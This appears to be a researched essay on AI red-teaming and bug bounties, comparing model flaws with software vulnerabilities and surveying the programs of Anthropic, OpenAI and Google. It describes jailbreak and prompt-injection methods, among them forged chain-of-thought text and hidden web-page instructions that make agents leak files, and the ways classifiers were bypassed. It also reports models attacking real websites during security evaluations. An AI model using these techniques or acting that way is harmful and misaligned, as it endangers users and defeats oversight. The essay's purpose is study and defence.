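The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed a worker asking about pathogens. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, in February 2026. The company has since raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk at that time from "very low" to "low."

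After Anthropic found the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

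That check was weakest for the red-teamers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker in that job would have seemed to be doing the work well. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. With ten, the chance of including at least one would have been somewhat better than even, but a reader would still have had to tell the attacker's questions from those of an honest colleague.

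Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take weeks of repeated help. thezvi is less sure about that argument, since an attacker might be stuck on one step and need only one good answer. But thezvi rates the overall biological risk as low for now, and agrees with Anthropic that the likelihood of similar undiscovered mistakes is more worrying.

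Anthropic learned of another failure on these platforms in April 2026 from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the model itself or any customer data.

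Some red-teamers need a model with its filters off, but Anthropic gave that access too widely. Computer security has long had a rule, called least privilege, that each person gets only the access the job requires. Under that rule, a worker rating the tone of emails would have used a filtered model, and a biologist testing for weapons knowledge would have used an unfiltered one with every exchange recorded. Better vetting by the vendors would have helped less, since 50,000 people are too many to check closely and a nondisclosure agreement does not deter someone planning a biological attack.

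In three incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real websites during security evaluations hosted by outside organizations. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's agents had caused trouble. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed cover everything, whether anyone had warned the company, and how close one model came to obtaining funds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the incidents happened in third-party environments. The company has therefore asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

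### What AI companies took over from security

The security profession took about two decades to develop its main ways of paying for tests. Netscape's bounty came first, then consultancies and in-house teams hired hackers, and finally HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both date from 2012, turned bounties into a service that any company could buy. AI developers were using close equivalents of all these arrangements within two years of ChatGPT's release.

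They could move that fast because much of what they needed already existed. HackerOne had been inviting hackers, receiving their reports and paying them on behalf of software companies for more than a decade, so Anthropic did not have to invent a way to do it. Microsoft's grants also follow its earlier funding of security research through unrestricted gifts, which let the winners decide how to spend the money and required open results. In its announcement, the alliance explicitly cites security as a precedent, noting that independent researchers routinely find risks that a product's maker would miss.

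A security consultancy typically sends a few named employees under a contract that specifies what they may access. Data-work vendors, which did not come from security, may supply thousands of people whom the client never meets, on platforms designed for collecting training data. When AI companies began to run sensitive tests through these vendors, they had to rely on a large workforce they didn't know, a problem that security consultancies had mostly avoided by staying small.

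## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a software vulnerability?

The security industry built its contracts and bounty platforms around software vulnerabilities, which a tester can usually demonstrate on request and a programmer can usually repair. Model flaws are harder to demonstrate and repair, and people sometimes disagree about whether a given answer shows a flaw. These differences affect how much of AI red-teaming the security profession can simply take over.

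### Two flaws, from discovery to fix

SQL injection is one of the best-known software vulnerabilities. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer may paste whatever a visitor types, such as a surname in a search box, straight into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change every record. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, researchers first described the problem in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it is now rare in websites.

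A tester finds the vulnerability by typing unusual characters into a form and watching for an odd response. The same characters normally produce the same response, so the programmer can repeat the test within minutes and trace the response to the line of code that mixes the visitor's text with the command. A parameterized query fixes the flaw by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. The programmer then repeats the attack to confirm the fix and searches the code for other places with the same mistake.

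A jailbreak called chain-of-thought forgery won OpenAI's red-teaming hackathon in August 2025. Many models write notes to themselves, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The attacker supplies text that imitates those notes and concludes that the forbidden request is allowed. According to the MIT Technology Review article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, OpenAI researchers say their automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a very similar attack at about the same time.

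*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the attack, the models gave forbidden answers at most 4% of the time. The attack worked on every model but at very different rates, above 80% on three of them and between 17% and 52% on the other three. The paper also tested a prompt injection, with similar text hidden in a web page that an AI agent was summarizing, and the agent uploaded a private file in 56% to 70% of attempts.

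Ye and colleagues found the cause in a separate investigation. Developers put labels around each piece of text to tell the model whether it came from the user, a website or the model's own notes, but the models went mostly by how the text sounded. When the researchers reworded the forged notes in a plainer style and kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An absurd argument in the right style worked about as well as a plausible one. The researchers also measured how strongly a model's internal activity marked the forged passage as its own reasoning. Attempts with the weakest signal succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the strongest succeeded 90% of the time.

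This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't identify a line of code that a programmer could edit. The usual remedy is to train the model on examples of the attack. Ye and colleagues call this "whack-a-mole" because the model learns to recognize known versions without getting better at telling whose text it is reading. A model trained to distrust anything that resembles a chain of thought would also have to distrust its own. A developer can test the fix only by attacking the model again in as many ways as possible and counting how many attacks succeed.

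Ye thinks the problem may be unsolvable. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who admires the work, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to attack with prompt injection because companies combine training with other defenses. He was not sure this would be enough for highly sensitive uses.

### The arithmetic of chance

An attack on a model often works only some of the time, so its danger depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 tries.

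At the 1.4% rate Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, the formula gives an attacker a 50% chance of success after about 50 tries and a 90% chance after about 164. A program could make that many attempts quickly, unless the company noticed the failures and closed the account.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to answer it, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, which refused them all when asked once. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the true share may be lower, but a tester clearly can't infer much from a single refusal about how the model will respond to repeated attempts.

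The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, but real tests often break both assumptions. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on half of all requests and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that 45 tries per request will break 90% of requests, but they will break only about half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the success probability as following a statistical distribution, which allows for this kind of variation.

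Attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of 100 attempts that used identical wording on a model with its randomness switched off, so the run was close to one attempt repeated 100 times. The paper suggests checking for this by counting the distinct answers.

An attacker who needs many answers faces a harder task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety report for the models of that name, says that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. The exponential rise assumes that one failure ends the attack. If the attacker can retry each step, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of steps. For example, 30 steps at a 5% success rate would take about 600 attempts on average. Either way, a universal jailbreak saves most of the work,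 which explains why companies worry about it most.

### What "cannot reproduce" means

A flaw in an AI model normally shows up in some attempts and not in others. Some software bugs do this too, for instance when they depend on exact timing, but most don't. A software developer who cannot reproduce a reported bug therefore usually suspects a mistake in the report or a difference between the two computers, and may close the case. If an attack on a model works 5% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work. A useful report of a model flaw gives the number of attempts and successes and the model's settings, and some bounty programs set a minimum success rate, such as half of all attempts.

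The same problem makes it hard to show that a fix has worked. If an attack still succeeds 5% of the time, 60 attempts in a row will all fail about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. For SQL injection, repeating the attack once and reading the code is usually enough.

Some attack results fail to reproduce because of how they are scored. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak method with a published success rate of 80%, whose prompts worked only five times in ten against the model they were designed to break. They also tested the judge, a second AI model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they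 set the judge to always give the same answer the same verdict. Some test sets had only ten prompts, so the figures are rough, but they show that two laboratories can get different results for the same attack because their judges label answers differently.

Judges can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a request into a language with little online text, such as Zulu or Guarani. One common method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate at 96%. A judge that scored answers on whether they were specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which the first method had counted as a success.

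### What a fix costs

Repairing an SQL injection vulnerability does not inconvenience legitimate users. It can even help them, since a customer named O'Brien, whose apostrophe might have broken the old search box, can now use it without errors. Blocking every apostrophe would also have stopped many attacks, but it would have blocked O'Brien too. Fixes for model flaws tend to resemble this cruder method, because the developer cannot remove the cause and has to teach the model, or a classifier, to recognize suspicious requests.

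OpenAI's report gives an example from biology of how making a model safer can also make it refuse more harmless requests. On a set of the company's most dangerous test requests, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers 10% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 4% of the time. But GPT-5.4 also refused 30% of harmless biology requests, twice as many as GPT-5.2. The most capable of the later GPT-5.6 models refused only 1% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the dangerous ones. Better training can evidently reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, since GPT-5.5 was nearly as safe as GPT-5.4 and refused far fewer harmless requests. Still, a company patching a software vulnerability rarely has to decide how many legitimate users to turn away.

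According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic expected its classifiers to block requests from many legitimate biologists and send them to a weaker model, and it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its fix for a reported cyber jailbreak had a similar side effect on ordinary coding requests.

Developers can rarely close a model flaw completely, so they often measure progress by how long an attacker needs, a measure few software companies would use for a vulnerability. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model the institute had tested could still be jailbroken, but that the time required for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

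Some security flaws can't be fully fixed either. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that nobody can fully patch, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system that directs traffic between the internet's networks and is too entrenched to replace. Security teams patch the specific attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add layers of defense so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. AI companies do much the same with jailbreaks. But security professionals treat Spectre as a notable exception, whereas model flaws ordinarily can't be fully fixed.

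### One trick, several companies

A single attack can work on models from companies that share no code. Cui and Ye told MIT Technology Review that after testing OpenAI's models, they got similar results from models made by Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In software, a flaw in one shared component can similarly put thousands of products at risk. Correcting that component usually repairs them all, whereas each AI company has to train its own model to resist the attack.

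A company can also release a model with a flaw that a competitor has already fixed, because coordinated disclosure to one company doesn't help the others unless somebody passes the report on. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

### When is an answer harmful?

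The seriousness of a flaw in an AI model often depends mainly on whether people could get the same output elsewhere. Software vulnerabilities aren't usually judged this way. If a stranger can read a company's customer records, the company has a vulnerability even if the records are also available somewhere else. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every weaker model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software vulnerability, and the company treated the jailbreak as minor. Sinha and colleagues note that critics fault much jailbreak research for ignoring whether a web search would have turned up the same content.

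Other disputes are about values. One tester might consider a cruel joke about a religion a flaw while another considers it acceptable satire, and a comparison with a search engine won't settle the disagreement. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), all at Microsoft Research, compare AI companies with early social media platforms, where moderators used the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down." Platforms that relied on their own employees' judgment often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the mistake when they decide internally which harms to look for.

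### A branch of security, or a question of values?

Sinha and colleagues call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of security red-teaming and think these differences are manageable. Security already has rules of engagement, ways of profiling likely attackers, disclosure procedures and shared tools, and they argue that extending these to AI would be quicker and cheaper than starting again. Security teams adapted in the same way to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Even when nobody can fix a weakness, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them.

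Gillespie and colleagues, writing before this argument appeared, take a different, "sociotechnical" view, in which a technology includes the people and institutions around it. They ask who decides what counts as harm, who does the testing, and how the work affects the testers. They accept that some red-teaming concerns security, but see much of it as closer to content moderation. Company testers, in their observation, may have no training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and employers seldom reward such knowledge. Their essay is based on observation rather than a new study, and it does not explain how testers should decide whose values to apply when people disagree.

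Prompt injection is the strongest example for Sinha and colleagues' argument because it has an attacker, a victim and usually a visible result, such as a stolen file. It also resembles SQL injection, since in both an outsider's text works as a command. David C warns that this resemblance is dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so there may never be an equivalent of the parameterized query. He has noticed that many people with web security experience misunderstand this difference.

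His advice still comes from security. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy," security's term for a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. While an assistant reads a stranger's email, it should have no more power than the stranger. The organization should keep detailed logs, since attackers usually need several tries, and should give up the project if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A security team could do nearly all of this after some retraining. Gillespie and colleagues' questions about values matter less here, although a company that accepts the remaining risk often accepts it on its customers' behalf.

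Security testers are trained to ask what an attacker wants, but that question doesn't help with harmful advice or bias. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a tester who poses as someone with a history of eating disorders and asks for diet tips. Such a user isn't attacking anything, and the same answer might be good for a different person. Bias can be even harder to see, because a model's assessment of one job applicant may look reasonable until someone compares hundreds of assessments.

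Sinha and colleagues anticipate this and advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about such harms. That helps with grading the answers, but a consultant who arrives after the team has chosen its tests can do little about a harm nobody thought of. Gillespie and colleagues have the better argument for this kind of flaw, because deciding what to test for is the expert's job.

A model's help with biological weapons falls between the two. There is an attacker, so the security profession's practice of working out who would attack, and how, is useful. OpenAI mapped the stages by which someone might obtain or modify a dangerous respiratory virus, had outside experts check the map, and uses it to test its safeguards. But a person without laboratory experience cannot tell whether an answer would work. Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the 350 questions in one test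 that OpenAI uses. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 55.5% on it, compared with an average of 22% for a group of 36 experts, but OpenAI still relied on specialists to write the questions and to provide an expert score for comparison.

### Who can do which work

The division of labor follows from how a tester can tell that something has gone wrong.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
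| Getting an assistant to leak files through a hidden instruction | Security testers | The file either gets out or it doesn't |
| Checking an AI agent's permissions, accounts and logs | Security testers | This is ordinary software security |
| Deciding how many attempts a test needs, and checking the judge | Statisticians and machine learning engineers | A few tries can miss a real flaw |
| Judging help with weapons | Biologists and chemists | The answer may be wrong or useless |
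| Testing in less widely used languages | Linguists and native speakers | Automated scoring can mistake nonsense for success |
| Judging advice on self-harm, eating disorders or medication | Clinicians | The same words can help one person and harm another |
| Looking for bias | Social scientists, lawyers and the people affected | Someone has to decide which differences are unfair |

Security people can take over the first two tasks almost immediately. They could also manage the others, since they already know how to agree on the limits of a test and write up the findings, but they should not make the final judgment on whether an answer about a virus or a suicidal teenager was dangerous.

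In 2013 the National Research Council advised letting individual occupations within security professionalize once their skills and boundaries had settled, and that advice fits AI red-teaming well. Testing AI agents for prompt injection is the kind of red-teaming most likely to professionalize, probably as a specialty within security. Virologists and clinicians already belong to professions with long training and colleagues who can challenge their judgment, and clinicians are also licensed. Many of them will test AI models for only a few hours a year, as OpenAI's expert network assumed, and would have little reason to join a new profession. A single qualification for all AI red-teamers would require either too little biology to assess the biologists or so much that it excluded nearly everyone else.

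## Do bug bounties work for flaws in AI models?

Bounties work fairly well for flaws that let someone hijack an AI agent, because a leaked file proves the flaw. They are harder to run for jailbreaks, because the company and the finder may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous, and an answer harmful enough to settle the question may be dangerous to share. So AI companies let anyone report a hijacked agent for money, but the largest rewards for jailbreaks mostly go to invited testers who sign nondisclosure agreements.

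### How a security bounty works

A company that runs a bounty publishes its *scope*, which lists the systems outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw the company will pay for. The rules Anthropic posted in May 2026 for its software bounty on HackerOne are fairly typical. They cover the company's code and infrastructure, and they rule out tricking employees, breaking into buildings and flooding a service with traffic. Hunters must send the steps for reproducing a vulnerability and a working proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real.

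The next step is *triage*. Someone at the company or the platform repeats the steps, then checks whether the flaw is in scope and whether anyone has already reported it. If several hunters report the same vulnerability, Anthropic pays only the first whose report it can reproduce. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty. The company then judges the flaw's severity, meaning how much damage an attacker could do, and bases the payment largely on that. Anthropic also promises not to sue hunters who follow the rules in good faith, and it lets them publish once it has agreed to the timing in writing.

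The company pays only for results, so the hunters bear the cost of every search that finds nothing.

Few companies copied Netscape's 1995 offer at first. Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's browser code, began paying $500 for serious bugs in 2004, and Google has run a bounty for its websites continuously since November 2010. Microsoft, which had long refused to pay for bugs, started a program in 2013, a year after the HackerOne and Bugcrowd platforms appeared. In 2016, the US Department of Defense paid hackers to attack some of its public websites in a program called Hack the Pentagon.

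### What AI companies pay for

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, traces the earliest AI bounties to 2021, when Twitter paid outsiders to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped users' photos. The winner showed that the algorithm favored faces edited to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

In April 2023 OpenAI opened a bounty on Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 depending on severity. Hunters had found 14 vulnerabilities by the next day, and the average reward was $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023). But the program covered only OpenAI's software. It excluded jailbreaks and getting the model to explain how to do bad things, according to htxt.co.za, a South African technology site. Hunters could not publish what they found. OpenAI asked people to report model safety problems through a separate form, explaining that these are not discrete bugs that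 engineers can fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

Anthropic was the first large developer to pay for jailbreaks. When it announced a new program in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no company yet had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic was already running a small, invitation-only program. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards in areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

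The target was a set of classifiers guarding the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers received ten forbidden questions and had to get detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to more than five. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part, found that the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. That makes the result less impressive, because a classifier that blocked every chemistry question would also have passed the test.

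In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version, which refused fewer harmless questions, on a public website for eight days. Players had to get through eight questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team got through with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline one, and two used a different jailbreak for each question. The public therefore found a universal jailbreak in about a week, which invited testers had not done in two months. The bigger crowd, the looser classifier and the shorter list of questions may all have helped, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

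In May 2025, Anthropic returned to an invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). This time the bounty covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later that month, Anthropic moved the participants to a longer program on Claude Opus 4. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the current maximum as $35,000.

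In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic paid for jailbreaks. Google and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty that covered them. OpenAI had given some safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the prize to $50,000. The shorter list and larger prize suggest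 that OpenAI had trouble attracting enough effort, or that its models had become harder to break.

Google's bounty for abuse of its products has covered AI since 2023. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the company separates abuse from security because a vulnerability needs a fix, whereas a risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature that Google may want to keep and protect with extra controls. In October 2025 the company set up a dedicated AI bounty, after its managers admitted that hunters had found the old scope confusing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Bonuses can raise the new program's top reward from $20,000 to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

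SecurityWeek lists jailbreaks and prompt injections among the new program's exclusions, yet the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that Google rewards "rogue actions" caused by prompt injection. These accounts can both be true if Google pays for reports of harmful effects, not for prompt injection alone. In that case, a hidden instruction that makes an assistant unlock a door or send out private email could earn the top reward, while one that only makes it use a silly word would earn nothing.

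OpenAI made a similar distinction in March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that fall outside its security program. The bounty covers agents hijacked by planted text, agents that cause other material harm, leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

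| Date | Program | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI's security bounty | Anyone | Software vulnerabilities | $20,000 at first; $172,000 with bonuses since November 2026 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic's first classifier bounty | Invited testers | A universal jailbreak on weapons or hacking | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public challenge | Anyone | Answers to eight weapons questions | $20,000 |
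| May 2025 | Anthropic's second classifier bounty | Invited testers | A universal jailbreak on weapons | $25,000; later a reported $35,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty | Vetted applicants | One prompt that unlocks ten answers | $25,000 |
| October 2025 | Google's AI bounty | Anyone | Harmful actions, data leaks and model theft | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Hijacked or harmful agents, but no jailbreaks | $7,500 |
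| July 2026 | OpenAI's permanent biology bounty | Vetted applicants | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

### Why OpenAI asks for 50%

According to its announcement, OpenAI's public safety program requires a hijack to work at least 50% of the time, a rule that software bounties seldom need.

The rule makes reports quick to triage. If a hijack succeeds half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once.

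Attackers don't need that much reliability. If someone hides a hostile instruction on a popular web page and a thousand people's assistants read the page, an attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about a hundred of them. That attack would still fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

The critique calls the 50% success threshold "far too high of a burden" and would prefer a much lower figure, perhaps even a single success. It also reports that the program's detailed rules are more lenient than the announcement. They allow for less reliable exploits with serious effects if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. Paying for a single success would go too far, since the tester's own setup could have caused it. OpenAI could instead ask hunters for their success rate, then use software to repeat the attack thirty times. A hijack that works 10% of the time would succeed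 at least once in 96% of such tests.

### What do so few payouts mean?

By early June 2026, according to the critique, OpenAI's public safety program had rewarded six reports. The average recent payout was $250, the minimum. The critique dates the program's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards could cover either eleven months or ten weeks.

Even the shorter period averages fewer than three rewards a month. OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or more than eleven a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Its average reward over three months in early 2026 was $590.95, according to the Scottish technology site DIGIT, when the advertised maximum was $100,000.

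According to the critique, the most likely reason for the low count is that the systems are robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't rule out either of these two explanations because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected and why.

There is good evidence that the best models have strong safeguards against jailbreaks. Before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic tested it internally and through an outside bounty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* relays the company's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of several companies' models published in August, used its own methods and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than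 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It also found none for Fable 5, and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers' success with two of the models suggests they were capable of finding such jailbreaks, so their failure with the other two is evidence of strong safeguards.

A thousand hours is still a limited test. If people found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without a discovery would show, with 95% confidence, only that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Real searches are less regular, since people learn as they go, but a determined group could put in far more than 1,000 hours.

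A model with "no universal jailbreak" can still have many lesser ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding counts were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The post was written for 0DIN, the program Mozilla started in 2024 to buy reports of flaws in other companies' models. Although 0DIN's business depends on models having such flaws, its figures show a steep fall.

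Weak incentives could also explain a lack of winners. If one of Anthropic's 183 testers had won the $15,000 in 2024, the prize would have come to $5 per hour of the group's work. At those odds, many hunters will choose software instead. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it was raising its top security reward to $100,000. In November 2026 it increased most of its other security rewards and added bonuses, so the best reports can now earn $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the prize for a universal biology jailbreak and 23 times the public safety program's top reward.

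A jailbreaker may also value an audience more than a few thousand dollars. Pliny, for example, published the GPT-OSS jailbreak instead of entering OpenAI's challenge. A program that forbids publication has to pay enough to make up for the lost attention, and $250 would not be enough for many hobbyists.

The program's scope also affects the count, because a company receives few reports about flaws it refuses to pay for. The six rewards therefore don't measure how easily people can jailbreak ChatGPT. They are relevant to hijacked agents, but there the low count is harder to attribute to strong safeguards. The prompt injection that Ye and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models worked more often than the program's threshold requires. The same attack might fail against ChatGPT, which has more defenses than their test setup had, but it seems unlikely that only a handful of hijacks could be found.

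To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many people tried, for how long, how many reports they sent and why the company rejected some of them. Without a record of effort, a low count of rewards could mean either that the product is secure or that nobody uses the program. Anthropic published how many people tried its 2024 bounty and for how long, so the result of zero winners was informative. It also reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

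### Open to everyone, or by invitation?

The best argument for invitation-only bounties concerns weapons. To prove a universal jailbreak in biology, a tester has to produce both a working method and the dangerous answers it obtained. A public program would collect such reports from strangers and reward them for getting better at jailbreaking. Testing safeguards before release also means giving people access to unfinished systems.

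In 2025 Anthropic gave a more practical reason, that it could respond promptly and in detail to reports from invited testers. Public programs attract many poor reports, and that problem has grown since AI made them easy to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, July 2026) described how GitHub, the code-hosting service, had split its software bounty into a public and a private program for this reason. Private bounties have precedents in security, where HackerOne has offered them for years.

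Screening applicants means fewer people look for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for experience in red-teaming, security or biology, which Gray Swan's champion from Melbourne might have struggled to show before entering a contest. The critique suggests giving unproven applicants a practice environment with no sensitive material and using a language model to grade their attempts. That would let companies choose testers by ability while keeping most spam away from staff.

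Secrecy also leaves no public record of testers' work. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for GPT-5.5 covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a tester may be unable to tell another company that its model has the same weakness. Anthropic's rules for software bugs, however, expressly allow testers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. A person who wins OpenAI's biology prize may also have little to show a future employer, whereas hackers in the 1990s earned their reputations through published work.

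The danger does not justify all of this secrecy. In February 2025 Anthropic let members of the public try to get a demonstration model to answer questions about weapons, then reported how many people took part, how many succeeded and, in general terms, which kinds of trick worked. A company can withhold the prompts and answers from a biology bounty and still publish results like these. Limiting a bounty to invited hunters makes most sense for unreleased safeguards and for models with their filters off. Anyone with an account can already attempt to jailbreak a finished product, so a company that turns hunters away from one mainly loses their reports.

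### What carried over from security

Programs that pay for reports of hijacked AI agents work mostly like security bug bounties. Hunters send steps and a proof of concept to a platform, staff reproduce the attack, and the company pays according to the damage. The main addition is a rule about how often the attack must work. Routing reports is also easy, and OpenAI's safety and security teams forward each other any that arrive in the wrong program.

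Most jailbreak bounties have become more like contests, with a fixed list of questions and a single large prize. In June 2026 Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into minor ones, narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones. A security bounty would pay something for each level, but OpenAI's biology program guarantees money only for a universal jailbreak and makes smaller awards at its discretion. A tester who finds a reliable way to get one dangerous answer therefore can't know in advance whether they will be paid. Anthropic's newer HackerOne channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 accepts individual findings, which is closer to how security bounties usually work.

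Triage is also less certain. When Pliny posted supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic found that the model had not produced some of the outputs, according to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek. Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests to an older model, so a hunter can get an answer without beating Fable 5's safeguards. A bounty program has to establish which model answered before judging whether the answer was harmful.

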